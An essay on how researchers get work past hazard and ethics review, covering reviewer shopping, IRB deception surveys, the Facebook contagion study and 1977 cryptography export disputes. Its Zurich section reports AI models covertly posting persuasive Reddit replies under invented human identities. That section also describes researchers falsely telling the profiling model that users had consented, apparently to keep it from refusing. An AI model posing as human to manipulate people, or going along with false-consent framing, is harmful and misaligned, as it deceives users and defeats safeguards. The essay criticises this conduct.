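# How authors get work past hazard review, and how reviewers can respond

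## What hazard review is and the ways authors get round it

Hazard review is a check, before publication, of whether research could help someone cause harm. Ethics committees, licensing offices, employers and journals each carry out a version of it, in fields from virology to computer security and artificial intelligence. The research is usually sound. Reviewers worry about the harm that true findings and working methods could make possible, and leave error and fraud to others.

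The risk is usually called an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined this as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or just the news that something is possible, because a capable reader can work out the details from it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to the most potent of many facts that are already public. A reviewer who cuts a methods section reduces the data hazard but may not reduce the other two.

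Much of the argument concerns dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Because so much of biology is dual-use, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, set a narrower test for which work deserves scrutiny. The test is whether one can reasonably anticipate, on current understanding, that the research will yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" excludes most basic science, but there is still much disagreement to be had over whether other work meets the test.

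### What a reviewer decides, and on what evidence

A hazard reviewer can let a work be published in full or in part, delay it, or withhold it. NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools drawn from the board's 2007 framework, divides the decision into content, timing and distribution. On content, the reviewer may accept the paper as it stands, ask for more context, or ask the author to remove particular technical details. Publication may go ahead at once or wait until an agreed condition makes it safer. Distribution may be unlimited, restricted to people who need to know, or barred altogether. The tools presume openness and treat restriction as a rare exception. According to them, most scientific journals have no practical way to limit who reads a paper. A journal that publishes a paper in part therefore generally has to cut the same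 passage for every reader.

Reviewers have little evidence for these decisions. They usually see a manuscript, or earlier a proposal, along with the author's own account of what the work is for and how risky it is. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the current US rule on high-risk biology, also starts with the scientist's own assessment. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must judge whether the project meets the policy's definitions of dangerous work and attest to the answer in writing. The scientist's institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks the attestation. A new independent body then examines flagged projects. If the lead scientist has attested that a project raises no concern, it reaches that body only if the institution or the agency disagrees, or if a random audit selects it.

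*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes an executive order of April 1982 that likewise left the researcher who held the grant to judge first whether results were sensitive. This arrangement makes sense because the author knows the work best, and a reviewer who took nothing on trust would have to repeat the research. But relying on trust has risks. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) reports that congressional investigators approached US ethics boards with invented companies and counterfeit documents and found the system open to manipulation.

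### Three kinds of review

Ethics boards are the most familiar kind of hazard reviewer. The US version is the institutional review board, or IRB, a committee that must approve most research on people before it starts. IRBs can approve, reject or delay a study, or require changes to it, and Applied Clinical Trials' *The Ethics Police?* (2012) connects these powers with a good deal of frustration among researchers. Their job is narrower than hazard review in general. *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), a notice from the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives an IRB's primary purpose as protecting the rights and welfare of the people in the study. Under the approval criteria, as reproduced by The Chicago School, a board weighing a study's risks should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A study that hurt no participant but taught its readers something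 dangerous could therefore pass. How far boards should consider people outside the study was still unsettled in 2022, when SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, addressed the question in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Ethics boards matter here mainly because they show how researchers behave towards a reviewer they can't avoid and may resent.

Export control laws require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. They can apply to publication because journals and conferences have foreign audiences. Wallerstein notes that in the United States, cryptography that bore on national defence counted as a munition and needed a licence under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The reviewer in this case is a government office, and authors who don't comply risk prosecution. What the laws cover depends on their lists and definitions, including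 the definition of an export.

Employers and journals make up the remaining kind. An employer has authority over authors because they work for it, and AI companies have lately tightened their rules on what staff may publish. A journal controls only what it publishes itself, so an editor who declines a paper cannot stop another journal from publishing it. Government advisers sometimes review manuscripts as well. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* records that in September 2005 the board reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and concluded that the work should be published openly. The 2026 US policy largely leaves journals to decide how to handle potentially dangerous work. It recommends that they consider procedures for such work, and it requires authors to describe their precautions in a cover letter if the journal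 advises them to identify the work there.

### Five moves

A workaround is any step that lets work reach the public without the review the rule intended, or without the intended result of that review. Five workarounds recur in the cases, and each exploits a different feature of review. The one-line examples below are invented.

In reframing, authors change how they describe a work's purpose or risk but leave its content the same. For example, "Defeating a common door lock" becomes "Assessing the resilience of a common door lock", with the same instructions inside. Reframing exploits the reviewer's reliance on the author's description. Review is most vulnerable when that description determines whether anyone reads further, as a written attestation often does.

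Splitting means dividing a result into parts that each look less hazardous than the whole. For example, one paper might explain how to find a flaw in an alarm system, and a second, months later, how to set it off. Reviewers usually assess one paper at a time. NSABB's tools do prompt them to consider whether information would have to be combined with other information to pose a threat, and whether that other information is already available. An editor can check this against the published literature, but hardly against a companion paper that the author has not yet submitted.

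The third way round review is to use another outlet, such as a talk, book, blog, code repository or second journal, in place of the reviewed one. *A journal asks an author to drop a table, and the author shows it on a slide at a conference.* This works where a rule covers only one medium. NSABB saw the problem early and listed departmental seminars, posters, project web pages and grant notices among the points at which research gets out. But its tools are advisory, and the board did not intend them for every abstract and poster. A little-known outlet can matter as much as a famous one. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, observes that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to release a technological hazard permanently.

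An employer has authority only over its employees, so work it refuses to clear can still be published by an outside coauthor. For example, a company may block a paper that the employee's coauthor at a university then posts. Such cases are hard for outsiders to judge, because the coauthor may have done half the work and have every right to publish it. Public rules also have limited reach. The 2026 policy is enforced through federal funding, so an institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, with a warning that failing to do so may count against it if it later applies for funds.

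Reviewer shopping means submitting the same work to another board or journal after an unwelcome decision. *One ethics board rejects a study, and the investigator sends the same file to a second board without mentioning the first.* This can work because reviewers disagree and keep no shared record of refusals. Biomedical researchers have complained of inconsistent results from one IRB to the next, according to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that, in the congressional test of 2009, Coast IRB approved the fake protocol after two other independent boards had turned it down. *Under scrutiny*, a trade-press article on shopping, quotes Helen Panageas, a hospital official, who thought that boards unaware of one another's concerns were "operating in a vacuum".

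### Concealment, use of a gap and open refusal

The five moves describe what an author does, but not what the reviewer knew or what the rule allowed, and the cases differ a great deal on those two points. Concealment is a workaround that depends on the reviewer not knowing or being misled. Use of a gap is a workaround that the letter of the rule allows, and the author often doesn't hide it. Open refusal is publishing, or announcing plans to publish, against a reviewer's known decision.

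The same move can fall under any of these headings, as reviewer shopping shows. Hiding the first board's rejection from the second is concealment. If no rule requires disclosure and the investigator doesn't mention the rejection, people will disagree about whether that is concealment or use of a gap. If the investigator encloses the rejection letter and argues that the first board was wrong, that is closer to an appeal. The inspector general of the US health department, who raised the problem of IRB shopping in 1998, made a similar distinction. FDA stressed that the inspector general had never called it improper to challenge a negative decision or to seek another board's opinion. The inspector general's worry was that the second board would not know of the first one's concerns.

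How much blame an author deserves depends, at least roughly, on these differences. Concealment takes away the reviewer's chance to decide, and it harms honest colleagues too, because a reviewer who has been deceived once will ask more of everyone. An author who uses a gap has followed the rule as written, so whoever wrote it shares the responsibility, but an author who knows what the rule was for is still partly responsible. An author who openly refuses accepts the consequences and lets others judge the argument. But a dangerous method is just as useful to a malicious reader whether its author lied about it or published it on principle. An open quarrel may even make it more useful, because clumsy attempts at suppression can signal that an idea is valuable, as Bostrom points out.

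Each category needs a different remedy, so confusing them does practical damage. To counter concealment, a reviewer needs facts from a source other than the author, which means disclosure duties, audits and penalties. Under the US Government policy, the independent body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, and institutions certify their applications under penalty of law. An audit can't close a gap in the rules, because work in the gap falls outside them even when the author answers honestly. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including software for designing new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, and only new wording could change that. A group convened by the White House science office is to monitor the area. Open refusal may call for an appeal process in which both sides give reasons, or for sanctions, and in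 some cases for the reviewer to admit having been mistaken or having had no authority.

The recorded motives are mostly ordinary. Researchers complain of delay, paperwork and demands they consider absurd. Some feel that a board has treated them unfairly, and Keith-Spiegel and Koocher argue in *The IRB paradox* (2005) that this feeling can lead to deliberate deception. Esvelt notes that scientists who fear a rival will publish first have a reason to keep their plans private. If they do, they face their first safety questions after the work is done. Others believe that openness protects the public better than secrecy.

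### What the record leaves out

Honest revision can look exactly like reframing. A reviewer using NSABB's tools may ask for a fuller account of a paper's value to public health, the laboratory's safety measures and the care that went into the decision to publish. An author who complies will produce a second draft that sounds more reassuring than the first. When two teams revised disputed manuscripts on H5N1 avian influenza in 2012, they added data and clarified earlier findings, including that a virus was less deadly under certain conditions than readers might have supposed, according to a presentation to COGR (2012), an association of US research institutions. The authors were answering questions from outside experts, but someone comparing only the two drafts would see the risk described in milder terms and could not tell why. Telling honest revision from reframing requires knowing who asked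 for the change, whether the content changed along with the wording, and whether the reviewer saw both versions. That evidence is in correspondence that rarely becomes public.

Successful concealment is even harder to find, because the reviewer never learned of it. Asking about a practice can lead to little, as happened with IRB shopping. In 2002 the FDA considered making investigators disclose earlier reviews and asked the public how common shopping was. It received 55 comments. Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice and did not think it a serious problem. The federal office that oversees research on human subjects also saw no reason to believe that it happened regularly. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) withdrew the proposal on the grounds that shopping either did not occur or was not enough of a problem to justify a rule.

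That decision was defensible, given the burden the rule would have put on boards, but it is weak evidence that shopping was rare. A board can't report shopping that an investigator has hidden from it, so the comments would have looked much the same whether shopping was rare or well hidden. The FDA itself had noted in 2002 that breaches of a disclosure rule would be hard to detect. The lack of reports doesn't show that shopping was widespread either, and the inspector general had heard of only "a few situations".

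Known cases are therefore a biased sample. Open refusals are easy to find because the authors announced them, and so are gaps that people used in public. Concealment comes to light mainly when it fails or when someone later talks. Successful review is also missing from the sample. Esvelt credits institutional biosafety committees with preventing countless errors, which never became public because they were prevented. An author who quietly withdraws a paper on a reviewer's advice leaves no more trace than one who lies successfully. So a count of famous cases can't show how often authors evade review or how often review succeeds. For ethics boards, at least, some researchers have collected other evidence by asking investigators directly and anonymously what they have done.

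## What investigators admit about getting round ethics boards, and two disputed studies

Most of the evidence cited on investigators who evade ethics boards comes from two 2005 publications. The psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher collected stories of deceit and proposed an explanation for it. Brian Martinson, Melissa Anderson and Raymond de Vries surveyed several thousand scientists and reported the results as percentages. Later writers have sometimes conflated the two, which makes the case for widespread deceit look stronger than it is.

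### Stories of deceit

Keith-Spiegel had heard of researchers at various institutions, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences, who had found ways to avoid oversight they considered onerous. She and Koocher printed some of these stories in *The IRB paradox*, and she retold three in an interview, *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006). One investigator collected most of her research data as ordinary coursework and later asked her board for permission to use it as data gathered for other purposes. Another sent his board elaborate, tedious protocols that distorted or left out whatever it might object to. A third never applied for approval. Koocher, interviewed for *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), described another investigator who routinely began collecting data before approval arrived. He also described one who lost two appeals, then submitted a paper with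 contrived data and claimed that his procedures had met the board's requirements.

Nearly all of this is concealment, including the coursework case. The investigator had wanted the data for research all along, so she gave her board a false account of her purpose, which was the one point that mattered. The case might look like use of a gap because she went to the board before using the data.

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher explain such conduct with organizational justice theory, which researchers use to study how fairness at work affects employees. According to the theory, misconduct rises when people see a system as unfair, arbitrary or biased. People judge whether the procedure is consistent and gives them a say, how decision makers treat them, and what explanation they receive. One board that Keith-Spiegel had heard of explained its decisions very poorly, announcing rejections in a form letter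 with an X in a box marked "Disapproved". If the theory is right, an overzealous board can leave participants less safe, because angry investigators stop telling it the truth and the board rarely finds out.

The stories are weak evidence that harsh boards lead investigators to deceive them, though the idea is plausible. They don't include a count of all the investigators who dealt with each kind of board, so they can't show whether deceit is more common under harsh boards than under mild ones. An investigator who has lied to a board also has a strong motive to describe it as impossible. Deceit could also be the cause of the harshness, since a board that has caught someone lying will probably become stricter.

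Keith-Spiegel ran a more controlled test. She asked researchers to read a short account of an investigator who committed scientific misconduct after his board turned him down. The account varied between readers in how fairly the board treated him. Those who thought he had been treated badly were much more sympathetic to him, though they still disagreed with what he did. So unfair treatment makes colleagues readier to excuse misconduct, which may matter in a department where people know what their colleagues are doing. The experiment didn't test whether unfair treatment also makes researchers readier to commit misconduct.

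Keith-Spiegel and Koocher also published a survey in 2006, which is easy to confuse with the stories. They asked federally funded investigators what qualities they wanted in an ethics board. Fair and respectful treatment ranked first, and protecting research participants ranked seventh. Koocher recalls that they posted more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires and got between 400 and 600 back. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* presents the survey under a line about investigators admitting to deceit, and Koocher told the interviewer that some respondents telephoned with stories of their own. In *Over regulating can put subjects at risk*, Keith-Spiegel says the published examples reached her as anecdotes. Both accounts of where the stories came from may be partly right. The survey ranked what investigators want from a board, and does not measure how many of them deceive one.

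### What 3,247 scientists admitted

Martinson, Anderson and de Vries came closer to a number. For *Scientists Behaving Badly*, a commentary in *Nature*, they surveyed 3,247 scientists with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The questionnaire listed sixteen kinds of behaviour and asked which of them respondents had engaged in over the previous three years. A third admitted to at least one of the ten most serious. Focus groups of investigators and compliance officers had decided which ones counted as serious, according to Heitman, Anestidou and colleagues, in *Do Researchers Learn to Overlook Misbehavior?*

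Two of the sixteen items concern the rules that ethics boards enforce. NIH's *Ethical Ambiguities* (2006), a guide for staff discussions of the survey, lists them as "ignoring major aspects of human-subject requirements" and "circumventing certain minor aspects of human-subject requirements". About 250 respondents (7.6%) admitted circumventing minor aspects. Far fewer admitted ignoring major aspects. Bioethics Today's *Scientists Behaving Badly* puts that figure at "less than 2 percent", a ceiling that also covers falsification and plagiarism.

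These figures are hard to interpret, partly because respondents decided for themselves what was major and what was minor. The NIH committee placed many of the sixteen behaviours in a grey zone and complained that the published article gave neither the questions nor the instructions. A letter in ASM News' *Scientists Behaving Badly* made a similar complaint about the most frequently admitted of the ten serious items, changing a study's "design, methodology or results" under pressure from a funder. That item combines changing a design on a funder's advice, which is often sensible, with changing results, which is fraud. "Circumventing minor aspects" is just as broad and could mean filing a consent form a week late or keeping a procedure from the board.

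Neither survey item covers lying to a board. The 7.6% would include an investigator who described a study honestly, won approval and then skipped a requirement in the laboratory. It might not include someone who misled the board and then followed the approved protocol. The percentages are also shares of everyone who replied, and much NIH-funded work involves cells or animals rather than people, so the rate is presumably higher among scientists who deal with an ethics board.

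Survey respondents tend to under-report conduct they are ashamed of, and people with the most to hide may not reply. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, a systematic review of misconduct surveys, found that postal questionnaires produced fewer admissions than those handed out in person. Respondents' sense of anonymity is the likeliest reason to trust one figure over the other, but the review could not determine which was more accurate. One survey in the review offered a stronger guarantee of anonymity by having some respondents toss a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or mark "yes" regardless. No one could tell what any single "yes" meant, but researchers could still work out the overall rate. Admissions didn't rise, which suggests that the people in that survey already trusted its anonymity.

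The 7.6% figure shows that bending rules they consider minor isn't highly unusual among funded scientists. But the percentages come with no information about how each respondent's board had behaved, so they can't be used to test Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's claim that harsh boards lead to deceit.

### Reviewer shopping and the legitimacy of boards

Sponsors and investigators can shop among IRBs without lying. When a trial runs at many hospitals, the same protocol may routinely go to many boards, giving the sponsor several verdicts on one study. The FDA's withdrawn proposal showed that no general US rule required investigators to tell the next board about an unfavourable verdict.

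US rules do impose such a duty on some emergency studies. These studies may enrol patients who are in no state to consent, on condition that if one board rejects the study, the other boards reviewing it are told. *More Than Cheating* (Spellecy and May, 2012) relates an account of a multicentre trial in which someone withdrew the application from one institution when rejection was imminent. That left no rejection to report, so the other boards missed the same information that a lie would have kept from them. The withdrawal seems to have exploited a gap in the rule without breaking it, because the duty began only with a formal decision. Proposals to make authors disclose earlier refusals have to deal with the same gap.

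Spellecy and May, two bioethicists who had sat on IRBs, think such conduct raises a question about the boards as well as the investigators. Drawing on legal philosophy, they argue that rules can guide people's behaviour only if people can know what the rules require. H. L. A. Hart treated a failure to communicate the rules as a "pathology" that can undermine a legal system's legitimacy, and Spellecy and May see this failure in IRB review. They cite a review of 43 studies in which US boards differed in how they applied the federal regulations, how long they took and what they decided. The same board may also read a rule differently from one meeting to the next, depending on which members attend.

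Spellecy and May give examples of rules that are hard for investigators to follow, some because they are so detailed and others because they are vague. A study that might regularly enrol prisoners has to fit one of four categories, needs a prisoner representative on the board at every stage, and in some cases requires approval from the Secretary of Health and Human Services. For adults who have trouble understanding a decision to take part, the regulations require only "additional safeguards" and do not define the group. Spellecy and May also point to the University of Pittsburgh, which exempted a scientist's work connected with the discredited stem cell research of Hwang Woo-Suk from full review, based on information from that scientist. They treat the episode as part of a common misunderstanding about what qualifies for exemption.

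A more contentious part of the argument is that a system's legitimacy depends on acceptance, so it may lack authority over the people subject to it if they widely disregard it. Spellecy and May acknowledge that this idea is controversial. One problem is that investigators could strip any rule of its authority by breaking it often enough. The argument also requires the disregard to be widespread. Spellecy and May write of "widespread cheating", but they rely on a news report and on Martinson's survey, in which only 8% of respondents admitted to circumventing even minor requirements.

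The argument that the rules are unclear is stronger, and it fits board shopping rather well. When two competent boards read the same regulation differently, an investigator who asks for a second opinion may have a fair objection to the first. The argument fits Keith-Spiegel's stories badly. Unclear rules can excuse an investigator who misjudges what a board wants, but the man who cut the controversial parts out of his protocol did so because he knew his board would object to them.

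Spellecy and May propose that boards see helping ethical research go ahead as part of their job. A board that thinks only of protection will lean towards refusal, because a study that never happens can't hurt anyone. Under their proposal, boards would presume, for instance, that a consent form's wording is adequate unless there is a reason to change it. Minor wording changes are by far the most common revision boards demand, and in a trial with many sites each change may have to go back to boards that have already approved the form.

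Such complaints continue. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, call the present an era of "hyper-protectionism". Evan Morris, who works on brain imaging, recalls asking the Indiana University board in 2006 for permission to be a healthy volunteer in his own study so that his students could watch. The board asked how he would obtain consent from himself. It approved the request after the semester had ended.

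### Why a grievance does not license deceit

Koocher says that boards are not responsible for investigators' wrongdoing, and Spellecy and May state that they do not condone cheating. The main argument against letting the grievance excuse the deceit is that the people in the study bear the risk. They have no part in the investigator's quarrel with the board over paperwork, delay and pride, and may never learn of it. For example, when a teacher disguises an experiment as an assignment because she finds the committee arrogant, her students lose the protection of review.

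Investigators are also poor judges of which demands are silly. A board that has made ten pointless requests may make an eleventh that matters, and an investigator who has stopped answering honestly will miss it. Investigators with a real complaint can appeal, go to the institution's leadership or attack the boards in print, as Morris and colleagues did. These routes are slow and often fail, and every month of delay hurts a scientist whose grant is running out, but the board can still protect people in the meantime.

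The most sympathetic case of defiance is that of Werner Forssmann, a German doctor who in 1929 fed a catheter through a vein in his arm to his heart, though his boss had told him not to. The experiment founded cardiac catheterization and eventually brought him a Nobel Prize. Morris and colleagues have little doubt that a modern board would have objected, and they think it would have been wrong to. Forssmann knew the literature and had practised on a cadaver, and he put only himself at risk, which none of Keith-Spiegel's investigators could say.

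### The Facebook emotional-contagion experiment

In 2014 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an experiment in which Facebook had covertly altered thousands of news feeds to test how friends' positive and negative posts affected users' moods. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the company, which defended the study's purpose but later admitted that it had conducted it in the wrong way.

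The study was also linked to Cornell University, whose ethics board decided that it did not need to review the work. A company that experiments on its own users at its own expense also generally falls outside the federal rules. Morris and colleagues point out that these rules require review only of federally funded research and research by federal employees, and that institutions choose whether to review anything else.

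On those facts, the researchers used a gap in oversight, unless someone misled the board about the study. The users did not know about the study, but the board had decided that the work lay outside its remit. The gap is still uncomfortable, because the users had as much at stake as they would have had in a study that a board had to review.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A decade later, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment in which an ethics committee did have a role, but everyone involved described that role differently.

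The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that shifts their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI language models to write replies, which they posted from accounts that looked human. The forum bans undisclosed AI content. According to Ho (2025), in the Washington Post report *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the team started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them had been shadow-banned, so other users could no longer see their posts. The other 13 kept posting, and the moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments.

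*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft, describes three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which a separate model had guessed from up to 100 of that person's earlier posts and comments. The community-style condition used a model trained on replies that had won deltas. Generic replies earned a delta 17% of the time, personalised replies 18% and community-style replies 9%, against 3% for human commenters. The draft is unreviewed, and its results cover only 478 of 1,061 posts because the team dropped posts that users later deleted. Taken at face value, the results show that profiling people, the most intrusive part of the design, added almost nothing to the models' success.

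Some accounts used invented identities, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried about the forum, which depends on its members believing they are arguing with people.

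#### What the committee saw

The Ethics Committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in April 2024, a university official said in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). It was one of four studies in an application about using AI to reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse". The committee called the Reddit study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. (A press report archived by the AI Incident Database has a spokesperson saying that the board received notice only the month before the scandal. The approval number that the researchers gave the moderators, 24.04.01, fits the earlier date better.)

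The committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force, and the university holds the researchers responsible for what they do with them. But Ho reports that the researchers said the committee had reviewed and approved their approach and had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. Both accounts could be true if the committee approved the study and attached its advice. An experiment that depends on people not knowing might still follow the advice to "inform participants as much as possible", but it can't follow the advice to "comply fully with the platform's rules". The draft mentions the ethics committee's approval of the study but not its advice, so a reader would think the committee had been content with the plan as carried out.

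#### Whether the design changed

The forum's moderators also alleged that the researchers changed their method during the experiment without first consulting the committee. According to *META*, the post that revealed the experiment (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the committee had authorised "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones. If so, the committee never assessed the profiling of users, which later drew the attention of Zurich's data protection commissioner.

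The charge is credible but unproven. It fits the project's title and the conditions in the draft, and the moderators had corresponded with both the researchers and the university. But the moderators also had a grievance, and the university has neither confirmed nor denied the charge in its public statements. The application would show what the committee reviewed. The study's preregistration, a public plan that researchers file in advance, could show when the team decided on personalisation, but not whether the committee knew.

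The researchers may also have had a less fixed design to depart from than the charge implies. The moderators say that the researchers had cited a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has fully defined each study. Under such a rule, a team can fill in the riskiest details after review and still truthfully say it has approval. In the United States, by contrast, an investigator may not change a protocol until the board has approved the change. Morris and colleagues complain that this applies to even minor amendments, and that a project may have to stop collecting data while it waits. The Zurich case is a fair answer to that complaint, because a board approves a description of a study, and unless it reviews later changes, only the researchers know whether the description still fits.

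#### How the researchers and the university answered

The researchers themselves told the moderators about the experiment after collecting their data. They admitted breaking the forum's rule and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify such a study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Earlier experiments had used paid volunteers who knew they were being watched. The team argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that a malicious operator would give no warning.

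That is a serious argument for some deception. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist whom Ho interviewed, accepts that research of high social value can justify it. It is a weaker argument for not telling the moderators, who could have known about the study without any user knowing. The moderators have said that they would have refused permission. They also noted that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, with no live users. That design can't show how people respond when a machine answers them in a real discussion, so the Zurich team had a point about realism. But a likely refusal is a reason to ask for permission. The researchers later issued a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo.

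The university's position also changed. Replying to the moderators' complaint, the committee's chair said that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but defended publication on the grounds that the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. After the story broke, the university stressed that its committee had given cautious advice. It also promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments begin. It later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, so no Zurich researcher or student was working on it at the time. That account is hard to reconcile with a formal warning to the principal investigator, or with a draft that describes the study as approved by the university's committee. The data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, said that she could not yet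 tell whether to investigate the university or individuals.

#### Concealment or use of a gap

Whether this was concealment depends on the reviewer. The researchers did conceal the study from the moderators. The moderators enforced a rule against exactly this conduct, the researchers knew the rule, and the study would have ended if the moderators had found out.

The record firmly supports the claim that the researchers used a gap in the ethics committee's powers. The committee's advice was not binding, so they could set it aside without breaking any of its rules. If the lead researcher took the project outside the university after review, that widened the gap, because the committee then had no one left to supervise. The alleged switch to personalised arguments would be more serious. If the researchers knew that the committee had approved something else and didn't tell it about the change,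 that was concealment too. If the group application really left the design open, that was another gap, which the university had created.

The researchers also gave false information to the model they used to profile users. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions, in which the researchers wrote that the users had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented. The researchers most likely did this to keep the model from declining the task, though they have not said so.

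The moderators asked the university to prevent publication, mainly to deter other researchers from running similar studies. The committee replied that it had no legal authority to do so. The researchers then chose not to publish, and public access to their draft ended. Retraction Watch had already downloaded a copy, and it changed its link to point to that copy.

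## Cryptography and US export law, 1977 to 1997

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that it might be breaking the law on arms exports. The IEEE had been publishing articles on cryptography and was about to hold a symposium with more papers on the subject. Meyer pointed out that federal arms regulations covered the field. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), he claimed that the IEEE and its authors might be prosecuted under laws against arms trafficking, communicating atomic secrets and disclosing classified information.

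Meyer gave only his home address, but two reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the agency's director that summer, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work. According to Wallerstein, he cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative. So the letter had no official force, and no one had reviewed the papers or refused a licence. But Meyer read the law as requiring authors to get the government's permission before presenting mathematics at an open meeting, and the authors could not be sure that prosecutors disagreed with him. Dutch officials later applied European export law to a biology manuscript in a similar way.

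### Why Hellman gave his students' talks

Meyer named no authors, but the journal issues he listed were the ones with articles by Martin Hellman, an associate professor at Stanford. In 1976 Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie had published the ideas on which modern cryptography rests. The NSA accepted that they had worked without access to classified material, but an internal history declassified in 2009 shows that it regarded their technique as classified anyway. Hellman had tried to stay out of the agency's way, but its staff would not tell him which areas of research to avoid. Their silence was understandable, because a list of forbidden topics would have pointed to what the agency knew, but it left a cooperative author with no way to comply.

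Hellman and two students, Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle, had work to present at the symposium, due to open at Cornell University on 10 October. In a memo, Hellman asked Stanford's counsel, John Schwartz, whether they could go ahead. He conceded that secrecy about codes had been very useful to the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed cryptography too, because computers were creating new threats to privacy and commerce.

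Three days before the symposium, Schwartz replied that publishing the research would not in itself break federal law. Neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover unclassified work on codes. The remaining danger was the Arms Export Control Act. Read broadly, it could treat a talk about cryptographic methods as an arms export, though it was unclear whether a prosecution would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Schwartz noted that at least one person took the opposite view of the law. Hellman later recalled being told informally that Stanford would defend him but couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him.

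Schwartz also advised against letting Pohlig and Merkle speak, though students normally present their own work. He thought the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills because they were not Stanford employees, and that a long court case would hurt a young researcher more than a tenured professor. Hellman left the choice to the students. At first they wanted to give the papers themselves, but after talking to their families they agreed to let Hellman present them. They stood on the stage while he spoke, and the government took no action.

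Having Hellman speak in place of his students moved the legal risk to the person best able to bear it. It hid nothing, because the topic, the authors and the date were all public, and Hellman was as subject to US law as his students. The talks most resembled open refusal, although no one with authority had forbidden them.

Hellman has since become uneasy about his motives, though not about the result. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that during his disputes with the NSA he had stopped asking what was right and had followed his ego, thinking he would never have more influence on society. His memo to Schwartz still made a good case for publication, but authors are poor judges of whether to announce their own breakthroughs, even when the decision turns out well.

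### Voluntary review by the NSA

The government had much more power over inventors who applied for patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee filed an application for an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order included no reason, end date or mention of an appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978. Other researchers now had a reason to avoid official channels, because the inventors who used them had been barred from disclosing their work while the Stanford group had presented theirs freely.

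Inman asked an internal panel how to control publication, and it offered three choices: do nothing, seek new legislation, or try voluntary cooperation. Inman tried legislation first, but his proposed bill had no chance in Congress. Hellman doubted such a law would have worked anyway, because researchers would have given a hundred talks before submitting a paper. This is an example of the alternative-outlet problem, and here the First Amendment protected the outlets.

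The voluntary system came from the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they had not been able to assess the need for secrecy. None had sought a security clearance. They recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly return each manuscript with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and would explain those requests as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or comply. Davida was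 the only member of the study group to dissent, because he feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one.

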